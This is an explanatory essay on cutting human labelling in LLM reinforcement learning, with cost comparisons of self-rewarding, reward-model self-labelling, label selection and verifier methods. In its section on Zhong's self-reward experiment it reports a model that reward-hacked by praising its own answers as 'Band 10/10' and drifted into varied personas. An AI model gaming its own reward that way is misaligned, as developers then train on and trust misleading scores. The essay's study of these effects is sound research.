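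A judge's bias toward its own writing doesn't always decide the result. GPT-4o preferred Qwen3-8B's stories to its own 63.5% of the time. Using another model as the judge is the obvious remedy, but it won't help much if the two models have learned to write in the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were less overconfident when an answer was presented as the user's, but they measured confidence in factual answers, not preferences between stories.

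In self-rewarding, the policy wrote all the answers in the group, and overrating them all equally does no harm under GRPO. The risk is that the policy overrates the answers most typical of its own style more than the others. Training would then make its next batch of answers even more typical, and after many rounds the policy could drift far from anything people had asked for.

### A model that chose its own reward

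*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) tested what happens when the policy has almost no outside standard. The experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts. Most asked about the model itself, including its feelings and its views on the risks of AI, and others described moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose a reward for it from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and GRPO used that number to update the weights.

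In 30 of the 60 runs, the follow-up prompt simply asked what reward the model would give its answer. In the other 30, it said the model was in training and could use this chance to shape itself. All runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order.

The reward for the rating depended only on whether it was a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to give itself a 9. But training made highly rated answers more likely, so the model could learn to write whatever kind of answer it tended to rate highly.

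The model turned out differently in every run. Some versions claimed to have human-like feelings. Others described bliss or love for the universe, wrote like a Party loyalist, or produced strings of hyphenated words with little meaning. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but afterwards the identities it gave ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong found that most versions were consistent from one answer to the next, so the changes weren't just random text.

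One version learned a very simple form of reward hacking, praising its own work in the answer with the phrase "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10."

GRPO can turn a small difference between ratings into a strong training signal. If the model gave 15 of a prompt's 16 rollouts a rating of 8 and the other a 9, the rollout rated 9 would get an advantage of about +3.87. Because random choices differ between runs, the policy could develop different habits in each run and then reward them.

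Anthropic's *persona selection model* could explain why so many personas were available. According to this model, language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text before they are trained as assistants, and the assistant is only one of these characters. Training without a clear standard might bring out others. Zhong's results fit this idea but don't test it against other explanations.

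Zhong describes the work, which used only one very small model, as mostly a toy project and says that most design choices were not tested separately. The claims about feelings need particular caution because many versions answered "yes" to almost any question. Zhong therefore also reported results without those versions. Even so, a model's claim to be conscious or suffering is poor evidence of either when training rewarded the model for whatever it rated highly.

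Zhong's experiment is best understood as an extreme case of RLAIF. Constitutional AI gives the judge written principles, and Yuan and colleagues use a rubric, but Zhong deliberately gave no criteria. The prompts also encouraged the model to talk about itself. Without an outside standard, a policy can learn to rate its own answers very highly even when nobody wanted them.

### Applying a standard and finding out what people want

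The argument for AI labels starts from the weaknesses of crowdworkers, who get tired, misread instructions and disagree with each other. A model can apply the same written principles to a million answers, usually at a much lower price. The labelling standard is also easier to inspect, because anyone can read the principles, whereas the standard behind thousands of separate human choices isn't written down.

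The human comparisons in *Constitutional AI* and *RLAIF* are the strongest evidence for this position. The claim that models judge consistently is less well supported. A model can reverse its verdict when the order of two answers changes, and in the study by Yuan and colleagues, changing the rubric cut agreement with people from 65% to 27%. Models are consistent in that a developer can repeat their judgements under controlled conditions and correct for some biases, but they don't automatically apply a principle the same way every time.

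The opposing argument is that a model's judgement can't establish what people want. A model can predict their preferences from earlier text and labels, but the prediction is useful only if it matches what people choose. The 26.6% figure illustrates this well, because Yuan and colleagues could tell that the other rubric was worse only by comparing it with human rankings. Zhong's experiment is weaker support because it shows what can happen without criteria, not with carefully written ones.

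Crowdworkers' labels don't fully show what people want either. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors followed the company's instructions, and their preferences were not necessarily those of its customers. A model can often replace human labellers when the label mainly records whether an answer follows the developer's rules, but it has to guess when the label is meant to record a reader's own reaction.

Human labels have been used both to apply rules and to record readers' reactions, so the two roles are easy to confuse. A model can apply a rule against helping with a weapon to new answers without anyone asking the public each time. However, if readers grow tired of long, enthusiastic replies, their choices will change, while a model that has learned to favour such replies will keep choosing them until someone compares its labels with new ones from people.

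## How much human labelling remains

Studies often say that a method needs only 10% or 15% of the usual human labels, but they count labels in different ways. A clearer measure fixes the result and compares the labels needed to reach it with and without the automatic score:

$$\text{label saving} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{with}}(a)}{n_{\text{without}}(a)}$$

Here $n(a)$ is the number of human labels that training needs to reach accuracy $a$. If ordinary training needs 10,000 labels to reach 70% accuracy and training with an automatic score needs 4,000, then training with the score needs 60% fewer human labels.

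Many studies instead report that a small share of the labels gets close to the full result. This can exaggerate the saving, because the last labels often add little. Suppose ordinary training reaches 69% with 5,000 labels and 70% with 10,000, while the new method reaches 69% with 1,500. The new method uses 85% fewer labels than the full set, but only 70% fewer than ordinary training needs to reach the same result.

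### A reward model that adds its own labels

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, train a reward model on 15% of the usual preference labels and let it label the remaining pairs of answers. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Despite the similar name, the method differs from SERL, in which a policy compares its own answers. It works in rounds:

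1. The reward model learns from the human-labelled 15%.
2. It gives each answer in the unlabelled pairs a probability of being good.
3. It keeps pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, and labels the higher one as preferred.
4. When too few pairs pass that test, it keeps pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers seem good.
5. It retrains on the new pairs together with the earlier ones, and stops when neither test finds enough pairs.

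Two stories about the bear and the seal with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 would pass the test in step 3. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, they would fail that test but pass the one in step 4.

The table shows how often the reward model scored the preferred answer higher, averaged over three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Source of labels | 15% of labels alone | 15% plus its own labels | All labels |
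|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | People | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summaries | People | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Stack Overflow | People | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

On average, the method's results were 0.3 percentage points below those from training on all the labels. The HH-RLHF and summary results are the best evidence that it replaces human labels. The UltraFeedback and Stack Overflow results are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and, on Stack Overflow, training on 15% of the labels without the method worked nearly as well as training on all of them.

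A further test on HH-RLHF with Llama 3 8B comes closer to measuring how many labels the method saves for the same result. Training on all the labels reached 70.5%. The method reached 68.6% with 15% of the labels and 71.8% with 60%, so it needed between 15% and 60% to match full labelling. If ordinary training needs every label to reach 70.5%, the method saves at least 40% of them. The test didn't include ordinary training on 60% of the labels, so ordinary training may not need them all either.

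The 15% also excludes human choices used earlier in training. Huang and colleagues set aside 30 of every 100 comparisons to teach the model to imitate the answers people preferred, 65 to train the reward model and 5 to supply prompts for reinforcement learning. The method reduces the 65 to about 10, so the whole process uses about 40 human choices instead of 95, a reduction of 58%.

It is less clear how much the labels matter to the final policy. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama policy trained with the self-evolved reward model won 96 comparisons against the one trained with all the labels and lost 114. But it beat the model from before reinforcement learning by only 116 to 92. Because reinforcement learning had such a small effect, the test is weak evidence of how much the labels matter.

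Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls between rounds if more than half of the confident labels are right. That condition seems too weak. A reward model that is right 70% of the time could get worse if its new labels are right only 60% of the time and it is retrained on them. In the experiments, the second round did reduce one model's accuracy on UltraFeedback.

### Buying labels where the vote is probably wrong

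Huang and colleagues chose their 15% at random. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead look for the questions where a label would help most. Their method, CARE, trains on majority votes that seem reliable and obtains reference answers where a wrong vote would do the most damage.

They measure the damage by computing the GRPO advantages twice, once from the vote and once from the reference answer, and taking the distance between the two lists of numbers. For eight rollouts on the bakery question, the distances look like this:

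| Final answers | Vote | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 75 three times, 84 twice, three other answers | Correct | 0 |
| 84 three times, five other wrong answers | Wrong | 2.83 |
| 84 three times, 75 twice, three other answers | Wrong | 4.81 |

A human label changes nothing in the first case. In the second, it stops the policy from learning 84, but no rollout is correct, so there is nothing to reinforce. In the third, it also identifies two correct rollouts, so labelling is most useful there.

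CARE has to choose before it has the reference answer, so it trains two small neural networks that take as input the policy's hidden states, the spread of final answers and the length of the rollouts. One network estimates whether the vote is correct, and CARE keeps the most reliable votes, giving less weight to the less certain ones. For the remaining questions, the other network estimates how many rollouts outside the majority are correct, and CARE uses this to estimate the likely distance. It buys labels for the questions with the largest expected distances and discards the rest. Each purchased label also helps to train the two networks.

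The main experiments used the DAPO problems and a label budget of 20%. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Votes only (TTRL) | Votes plus 20% random labels | CARE, 20% labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
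| Phi4-mini-instruct | 15.6% | 26.3% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

CARE achieved between 85% and 100% of the improvement from full labelling. Labelling randomly chosen questions added almost nothing to majority voting, because the policy still learned from wrong votes on the other questions. When the share of labels was raised to 40%, CARE matched full labelling on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Some of CARE's advantage comes from discarding questions. When Wang and colleagues dropped the questions labelled by vote and trained only on the randomly chosen labels, accuracy improved. They also tested a version that used the answer key to choose the labels with the largest distances but kept all the remaining votes. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 39.5%, 4.1 points below CARE. Removing doubtful votes therefore seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right labels.

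The selection takes little computation. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors took 22.17 hours with CARE, 8.25% longer than the 20.48 hours with random choice. For this comparison, CARE still processed the questions it would normally discard, so its usual running time should be shorter.

Human labelling would be harder to organise in a real project than in the experiment, which revealed reference answers that already existed. People would have to supply the answers while the model trains. With 64 questions per batch, CARE would require about 13 answers roughly every two and a half minutes at the reported speed, which is unrealistic for competition mathematics unless training pauses. The budget also applies to each batch, and training went through the collection twice. If CARE selected different questions the second time, it could have used reference answers for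 as many as 40% of the collection.

### Different ways to use a small budget

*DE-Venus*, which comes from Zhejiang University, Ant Group and other institutions, runs several label-saving methods in the same training system. This makes it easier to compare them. Its tests with Qwen3-8B-Base gave these averages:

| Method | Labels | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | None | 42.7% | 67.0% |
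| TraPO | 10% | 43.8% | 67.2% |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 100% | 46.7% | 69.0% |

TraPO and GeoMin both use the labelled questions to decide which majority votes to trust. TraPO keeps a vote if its support grows during training in the same way as support for answers known to be correct. GeoMin compares the rollouts' hidden states with those of rollouts it has already marked, much as CLUE does. GeoMin's lead over full labelling is small, so it is safest to say that it matched the full result with a tenth of the labels. With the same label budget, TraPO gained only about a point over using no labels, so the number of labels alone is a poor predictor of a method's performance.

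Another method in *DE-Venus*, PivotTrace, selects what to label before training. It discards questions the model can probably answer already, labels those of middling difficulty by vote, and sends the most uncertain ones to human annotators. Trained with 29.3% of the labels and 57.9% of the questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 49.5% in mathematics, compared with 49.2% for full labelling. PivotTrace can't adjust its selection as the policy learns, but annotators can do most of the labelling in advance, which makes it more practical than CARE when expert labelling is slow.

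A test on loan decisions shows that unlabelled data can also make results worse. *DE-Venus* sets the score from training on 500 labelled cases at 100. Adding 1,000 unlabelled cases raised the score to 111 with TraPO and 114 with GeoMin, but lowered it to 97 with plain majority voting or an entropy reward. The data come from a business and the paper omits the original scores, so outsiders can't judge how large these differences are in practice.

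### Label-free at one stage

A method can remove the verifier and still need the human data the verifier used. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes VeriFree, which needs no separate program or model to mark answers. The policy writes its reasoning, then VeriFree inserts the reference answer and uses the probability the policy assigns to it as the reward. For the bakery question, the policy might assign the reference answer, 75, a probability of 0.9 after reasoning that subtracts the 9 rolls, but 0.05 after reasoning that omits this step.

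If only one wording of the answer counts as correct, this reward has the same average as exact matching in RLVR, with less random variation. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a specialised verifier raised it to 65.9%. This is good evidence that some tasks don't need a separate verifier. However, VeriFree still needs reference answers, and all of its roughly 61,000 training questions had them.

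*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) uses a stricter term, "zero-label", for training that needs no reference answers or external reward model, only prompts, which someone still has to supply.

The table shows the main human inputs that remain in several methods, along with other models they rely on.

| Method | Labels or reference answers | Examples or rubrics | Prompts | Other models |
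|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Preference labels for helpfulness | Written principles | Harmful requests | A judge for harmlessness |
| Self-Rewarding | Human rankings to filter the scoring examples | 3,200 answers, 1,630 scoring examples and a rubric | Sample prompts for writing new ones | Llama 2-Chat writes the prompts |
| Self-Evolved Reward Learning | 15% of reward-model labels | Preferred answers to imitate | Questions with pairs of answers | – |
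| VeriFree | All reference answers | – | About 61,000 questions | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct filters the data |
| CARE | Reference answers within a 20% budget | – | About 17,400 questions | – |
| GeoMin | 10% of reference answers | – | Mathematics questions | – |
| TTRL and Intuitor | – | – | Questions without answers | – |
| Training-Free GRPO without reference answers | – | – | 100 practice problems | – |
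| ReFeri | Answers to the examples | A few worked examples | – | – |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, for selection | – | Three criteria for coding tasks | – | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | – | One trivial program | – | – |

The last column can leave out a lot of human work. Llama 2-Chat was trained on more than a million human annotations, and commercial judge models may well depend on human feedback too. Reusing such a model saves a new project from collecting those labels again. The project therefore needs fewer new labels, but this doesn't show that models could have reached the same performance without human labelling.

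### Labels for finding out whether training worked

The budgets above count only the labels used to train the policy, not those used to measure whether it has improved. A method with no training labels still needs some evaluation labels, because its own reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, as happened in the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues found an earlier warning sign, a steady decline in the share of correct votes before the policy's accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when they removed the wrong votes. But identifying wrong votes requires reference answers, and a developer without them would see only that the policy's answers increasingly agreed with one another.

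Evaluation doesn't need a large set when each question has a reference answer. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points would be obvious but a fall of 2 could be chance. The developer could use the same 500 questions, about 3% of the DAPO collection, at every checkpoint.

Choosing a checkpoint or a setting also uses evaluation labels. Wang and colleagues judge each run by its best checkpoint, which overstates how well methods that later collapse would work in practice, because a developer without labelled questions wouldn't know when to stop training. Huang and colleagues chose their thresholds of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.3 after testing several values. A fair count of the remaining human work would include the labels used for these choices and a separate test set for the final result.

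Evaluating stories and advice takes more human work than evaluating problems with a reference answer, because developers can check any number of new rollouts against the same reference answer. A preference label covers only the two answers somebody read. Each time the policy changes, people have to compare new answers, or the developer has to trust a reward model or judge that may make the same mistakes as the policy.

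### From labelling answers to building environments

Even when people label fewer answers, they may spend more time on the tasks and tests. Scale AI, which sells training data and services to AI developers, described such a shift in February 2026. Its head of product for agents and reinforcement learning environments told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026).

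Much of this work consists of building environments, simulated settings where a model can attempt a task. To teach a model to use a banking website, for example, trainers have to prepare almost every step a user might take. Someone must also decide what counts as success, such as the right amount reaching the right account.

The statement plausibly describes one company's business, but it is weak evidence about the industry. Scale AI sells these services and has an interest in presenting them as the future of training. Its figures are also shares of its work, so they don't show that labelling has declined. If the company's total work doubled while reinforcement learning's share rose from 25% to 55%, its other work would still have grown by 20%. Reinforcement learning can also include preference labelling, so the shares don't separate environment building from labelling.

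Research on coding agents independently supports the general point, but not Scale AI's figures. Even Self-Play SWE-RL, which uses no human-written tests, needs environments where the code can run.

An environment can save a lot of labour if many rollouts use it. One that takes 40 hours to build and marks 100,000 rollouts needs about 1.4 seconds of human work per rollout, far less than a person would need to read each one. If it marks only 100 before the website changes, it needs 24 minutes per rollout. Building environments also requires different people than labelling does, since a contractor who can choose the better of two stories may not be able to program a simulated bank or notice that its test accepts the wrong transfer.

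## What the cost comparisons count

Human work is only one part of what a method costs. A developer may save thousands of dollars on labels or training and then pay more for every question the model answers, so a fair comparison needs both. If a method answers $q$ queries, its total cost is

$$C(q) = L + T + cq$$

Here $L$ is the cost of labels, environments and other human work, $T$ is the cost of training compute, and $c$ is the cost of answering one query, including any extra rollouts and verification.

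As an illustration with round numbers, suppose that training a small model costs 10,000 dollars. Writing lessons for a large frozen model costs only 18 dollars, but each query then costs 2 cents more. The *break-even volume* is the number of queries at which the two totals are equal:

$$q^* = \frac{\text{difference in one-off cost}}{\text{extra cost per query}} = \frac{10{,}000 - 18}{0.02} = 499{,}100$$

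For 10,000 queries, the frozen model adds 218 dollars to the costs that both methods share, while the trained model adds 10,000 dollars. For a million queries, the frozen model adds 20,018 dollars, so training is cheaper. The formula assumes that both methods answer equally well, but they rarely do in published comparisons.

### The price of a preference label

In 2023, *RLAIF* estimated the cost of choosing between two summaries. For each judgment, GPT-4 had to read about 830 tokens and write 61, and it judged each pair twice, with the summaries in opposite orders. At the prices of the time, the two judgments cost just under 6 cents. A person had to read about 304 words, for which Google's annotation service would have charged about 67 cents, or about 12 times as much.

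Both prices are now out of date. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a human preference label at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a label from a leading model at less than 1 cent. In July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison listed DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, at $0.14 per million input tokens and about twice that for output. At those prices, the 2023 labelling job would cost about 0.03 cents.

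| Source of the label | Dollars per label | Dollars for 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 2023 estimate | 0.67 | 33,500 |
| GPT-4, 2023 estimate | 0.057 | 2,850 |
| Person, 2025 | 1 to over 10 | 50,000 to over 500,000 |
| Leading model, 2025 | under 0.01 | under 500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 | about 0.0003 | about 13 |

The last row assumes that the model gives short answers, as in 2023. If it wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, a label would cost about 0.14 cents, still a tiny fraction of the human price.

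These savings are large compared with the cost of computing. Reinforcement learning for the smallest *Tulu 3* model took 520 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $1,040, about a fiftieth of the price of 50,000 human labels at $1 each. Even the largest model's run would cost about $23,600 at the same rate. The financial case for training-free verification is therefore strongest where it replaces preference labels.

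Using a model to label data doesn't bring the human cost to zero, because people still have to check that its labels match what people prefer. Paying people for 1,000 comparisons would cost at least 1,000 dollars, far more than the 50,000 labels from V4 Flash. This check may become the most expensive part once a model does most of the labelling.

### Eighteen dollars against ten thousand

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* puts written lessons in a frozen model's prompt, and its main selling point is a much lower training cost. The paper puts that cost at about $18, compared with $10,000 or more for reinforcement learning. The $18 is the API bill for three rounds of practice, which used 38 million input tokens and 6.6 million output tokens within six hours. The $10,000 comes from the team's repeat of ReTool's training, which took about 20,000 processor-hours at a rental price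 of $0.50 an hour.

The ratio between the two bills is about 556, but they paid for very different things:

| Model and method | Learning cost in dollars | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, lessons | 18 | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, lessons | 4 | 29.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, lessons | 3 | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReTool | 10,000 | 29.6% | 67.0% |
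| Qwen2.5-32B, AFM | 10,000 | 29.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleTIR | 20,000 | 29.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ZeroTIR | 20,000 | 29.6% | 56.7% |

DeepSeek scored 80.0% without either method, higher than any of the trained models and with no learning cost. Letting it run code raised its score from 68.6% to 80.0%, a much bigger effect than the lessons had.

The models with 32 billion parameters make a fairer comparison, because they started within a point of each other. The lessons added far fewer points than ReTool, but each point cost about $0.91, compared with $267 for ReTool. A developer who needs a score of 60% can reach it with lessons only if further lessons keep helping, and the paper has no evidence that they would.

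"Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization" argues that guiding a powerful frozen model makes more sense than training a weaker one. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a product, but it doesn't show that lessons can replace reinforcement learning at a five-hundredth of the price, because most of the final score comes from DeepSeek's earlier training. DeepSeek paid for that training and recovers the cost from all its customers through the API price.

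The two bills also leave out the cost of the reference answers. If a checked answer to a competition problem cost 10 dollars, the 100 answers behind the lessons would cost 1,000 dollars, which is 56 times the API bill. The full DAPO collection of 17,000 answers would cost 170,000 dollars. The problems and answers already existed, so the team didn't have to pay for them. In a field without a public answer key, using fewer examples might save more money than avoiding weight updates.

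### When the trained model pays for itself

The paper acknowledges that ReTool costs less to run per problem than DeepSeek with lessons. A server with four graphics processors, rented for 2 dollars an hour in total, can run ReTool on about 400 AIME problems an hour, or 0.5 cents per problem. DeepSeek with lessons reads about 60,000 tokens and writes 8,000 for each problem. This costs about 2 cents, with most of the input discounted because the model has processed the same text before.

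The extra cost is therefore 1.5 cents per problem, and ReTool breaks even after about 665,000 problems. This holds only if the server is always busy. The rent stays the same when fewer problems arrive, so each one costs more:

| Problems per hour | ReTool, cents per problem | DeepSeek with lessons, cents per problem | Break-even volume | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 2 | 665,467 | 69 days |
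| 200 | 1 | 2 | 998,200 | 208 days |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | none | never |
| 50 | 4 | 2 | none | never |

At 100 problems an hour or fewer, the trained model never recovers its training cost. This supports the paper's claim that paying per query suits specialised services with little or irregular traffic. A user who can wait could instead save up the problems, rent the server for an hour and pay 0.5 cents for each.

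A break-even volume also doesn't account for differences in accuracy. Judging by the AIME 2024 scores, DeepSeek with lessons would solve 157 more problems in every 1,000 than ReTool for an extra 15 dollars, or about 10 cents per additional correct answer. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a correct answer is worth to the user.

For someone who already uses DeepSeek, the sensible comparison is with the same model without the lessons. The list of lessons adds tokens to every prompt, but DeepSeek also made fewer tool calls as it learned, so the running cost may hardly change. By that comparison, the 2.7-point improvement is modest but good value for 18 dollars.

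### Counting the verifier's calls

Selection with a verifier has almost no one-off cost, so nearly everything depends on $c$. The method of Kwok and colleagues compares attempts in pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly. With $N$ attempts there are $N(N-1)/2$ of them, or 190 for 20 attempts. Their tournament compares each attempt with its two neighbours in a ring, then compares the $k$ leaders with everyone, which takes at most

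$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. For 20 attempts and three leaders, this is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74. The true number is a little lower, because the algorithm skips pairs that it has already compared in the ring.

The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench V2 with 20 attempts per task. V1 is an earlier method that also compares answers in pairs.

| Selection | Comparisons in total | Success rate |
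|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, largest budget | 9,800 | 65.5% |
| Tournament, 1 leader | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Tournament, 3 leaders | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Tournament, 9 leaders | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| All pairs | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Stopping early makes sense for a user with a limited budget. V1's first 1,400 comparisons raised the score by 12.0 points, and comparing every pair would have added only 2.8 more while taking over nine times as many comparisons. The tournament uses comparisons more efficiently than V1, because with one leader it scored higher than V1 did with almost four times as many.

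Each comparison can also involve many calls to the verifier. The standard setting uses eight repetitions on each of three criteria, so 74 comparisons require 1,776 evaluations and 190 require 4,560. The more common case of five attempts has only ten pairs, so the tournament can avoid few comparisons, and the maximum is 240 evaluations. In each evaluation, the verifier reads two complete attempts and writes an analysis before scoring them.

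Discounts for repeated text can reduce this bill. The eight repetitions use the same prompt, so a provider may charge the full price only for the first. Prompts for the three criteria share less reusable text, because providers usually reuse a prompt only up to the first difference, and the criterion appears before the attempts. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, reading a prompt eight times costs as much as 1.7 full-price readings. Reading the prompts for all 240 evaluations would then cost as much as reading 51 at full price.

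### A cheap model at one eleventh of the cost

A news item that circulated in August 2026 credited the same kind of verification with raising DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 79% to 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the benchmark. The model reportedly did this by choosing among five of its own attempts, at about one eleventh of the cost of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

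The cost ratio appears in neither the LLM-as-a-Verifier paper nor the team's first announcement. In that announcement, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 86.4%. Neither source can be used to check how many verifier calls the ratio includes or which prices it uses, so it should count as unconfirmed.

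The starting score of 79% is plausible. According to noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, DeepSeek measured 82.7% for the July version of the model, and its use of its own test software may explain the difference. The claimed gain of 9 points is about twice the gain in the April announcement, but a different model and benchmark version could account for that.

The ratio of one eleventh combines two effects, and simple arithmetic separates them. Let one attempt by V4 Flash cost 1 unit and let the verification of all five cost $v$ units. The whole procedure costs $5 + v$, so if that is one eleventh of the cost of Fable 5, then

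$$\text{cost of Fable 5} = 11(5 + v)$$

For five attempts by V4 Flash to cost one-eleventh as much as one attempt by Fable 5, a Fable 5 attempt would have to cost 55 times as much as a V4 Flash attempt, even if verification were free. If verification cost as much as the five attempts, the factor would be 110. The saving therefore comes entirely from V4 Flash's low price, and sampling and verification reduce it from a factor of at least 55 to 11.

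A price gap of this size is possible. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that V4 Flash costs about $0.03 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. Willison reports that the models that score higher on the index, including Fable 5, cost between $0.40 and $3 per task, or 13 to 100 times as much. A factor of 55 is within that range, and a factor of 110 is slightly above it. This is only a rough check, because Terminal-Bench tasks may use more or fewer tokens.

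Judging the attempts could easily cost more than producing them, and a comparison that left out the cost of judging would then be badly wrong. Suppose each attempt is 20,000 tokens long and V4 Flash judges them in the standard setting. The 240 evaluations would read 9.6 million tokens, which would cost about $1.34 at the full input price or about $0.29 with the discount described above. Producing five attempts at $0.03 each would cost only $0.15. A team could lower the cost of judging by using one evaluation per pair, but it would lose some accuracy.

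Verification accounts for the rise from 79% to 88%, at no less than five times the price of a single attempt. Whether that is good value depends on what else the money could buy. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model of similar ability, costs about 0.05 dollars per task on the same index, so five attempts by V4 Flash cost about as much as three by Luna. Fable 5 could also be run with a verifier. A useful experiment would give several models the same budget per task, for either longer reasoning or more attempts, and compare their scores.

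The April preview of V4 Flash scored 61.8% in DeepSeek's tests, and the July version scored 20.9 points higher, which noze attributes to new training on the same architecture. This gain is more than double the one claimed for verification, and users get it from a single attempt. DeepSeek paid for the training once and can spread the cost over all its customers' queries.

### Fewer training steps for a higher price

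Kwok and colleagues report efficiency gains of about 1.1 times in mathematics and 1.8 times on a robot task when a verifier supplies the rewards. They measure these gains in training steps, which leaves out the added work of running the verifier at each step.

Suppose an ordinary step costs $s$ and the verifier adds $v$ to it. If training becomes $e$ times as efficient, the total cost falls only when

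$$\frac{s + v}{e} < s, \quad \text{or} \quad v < (e - 1)s$$

The verifier has to add less than about 10% to the cost of a step in mathematics, and no more than 80% on the robot task.

The 10% limit is hard to meet with a tournament. For a group of eight rollouts and three leaders, the verifier makes at least 20 comparisons of two rollouts each, so it reads at least 40 rollouts for every eight that the policy writes. Reading a rollout takes less compute than writing one, and the training step also includes the weight update, but evaluating each pair even once may exceed the limit. The robot result is more promising, particularly if a developer can use it on real robots, where every attempt takes time and wears out equipment.

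### A score for one extra token

Most of these costs arise because the verifier has to read each answer after the policy has written it. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this second pass by reading a score from the policy as it finishes its answer. Earlier methods train a policy to write a solution and then, from a separate prompt, a verification. According to the paper, the separate verification doubles the inference computation for each sample, while LaSeR adds at most one token.

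The method chooses a token that the model has no use for in ordinary text. After the last token of a rollout, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, including this one. The score is

$$r_s = \beta_v\left(\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y) - c_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $z$ is the unused token, $\beta_v$ is 0.1, and $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-probability of that token before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, $c_{\text{ref}}$ is −23. A log-probability of −23 therefore gives a score of 0, and −13 gives a score of 1. A rollout with a log-probability of −16 scores 0.7, and LaSeR classifies it as correct because the score is above 0.5. Even at −13, the model would write the unused token only about twice in a million tries, so the score hardly interferes with its answers.

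There is no reason to expect an untrained model to encode correctness in this way. LaSeR trains the model to do so during GRPO by penalising the squared difference between the score and the correct reward, which comes from a reference answer. The penalty adds almost no computation, because the training software already calculates token probabilities for each rollout. But LaSeR depends on this training, so it is not a training-free verifier. It lowers the cost per query for a developer who already has an answer key and plans to run reinforcement learning anyway.

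In mathematics, the low-compute score worked well. Yang and colleagues measured it by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right and wrong solutions, which is low if either accuracy is low. Qwen2.5-7B trained with LaSeR reached 79.6 out of 100 when judging its own solutions, compared with 49.2 for the version trained with ordinary GRPO and asked to check its work in a second prompt. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters reached 80.0 on the LaSeR model's solutions. The policy's accuracy at solving problems also rose slightly, from 41.8% to 42.7%.

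To verify five attempts at a problem, LaSeR uses five tokens, while LLM-as-a-Verifier uses up to 240 evaluations in its standard setting. But LaSeR needs access to the policy's weights and has learned to judge only that policy's answers, so the two aren't interchangeable. LaSeR was also weaker outside mathematics. When the team trained Qwen3-4B on general reasoning questions, the verification score stayed between 65 and 70, and using it as part of the reward made the policy worse. Weighting votes by the scores still improved accuracy, which is a good result for one token per answer.

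## What the energy argument can and cannot show

The energy argument for training-free methods is that updating a model's weights takes a lot of electricity, which frozen-policy methods avoid by never updating them. Tencent's *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls fine-tuning "environmentally unsustainable", even for smaller models.

The team's cost analysis gives processor-hours, token counts and prices, but no electricity measurements. Prices are a poor guide to energy use because a rented processor costs the same per hour whether it is working or waiting, and an API price includes the provider's hardware, staff and profit.

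### From processor-hours to kilowatt-hours

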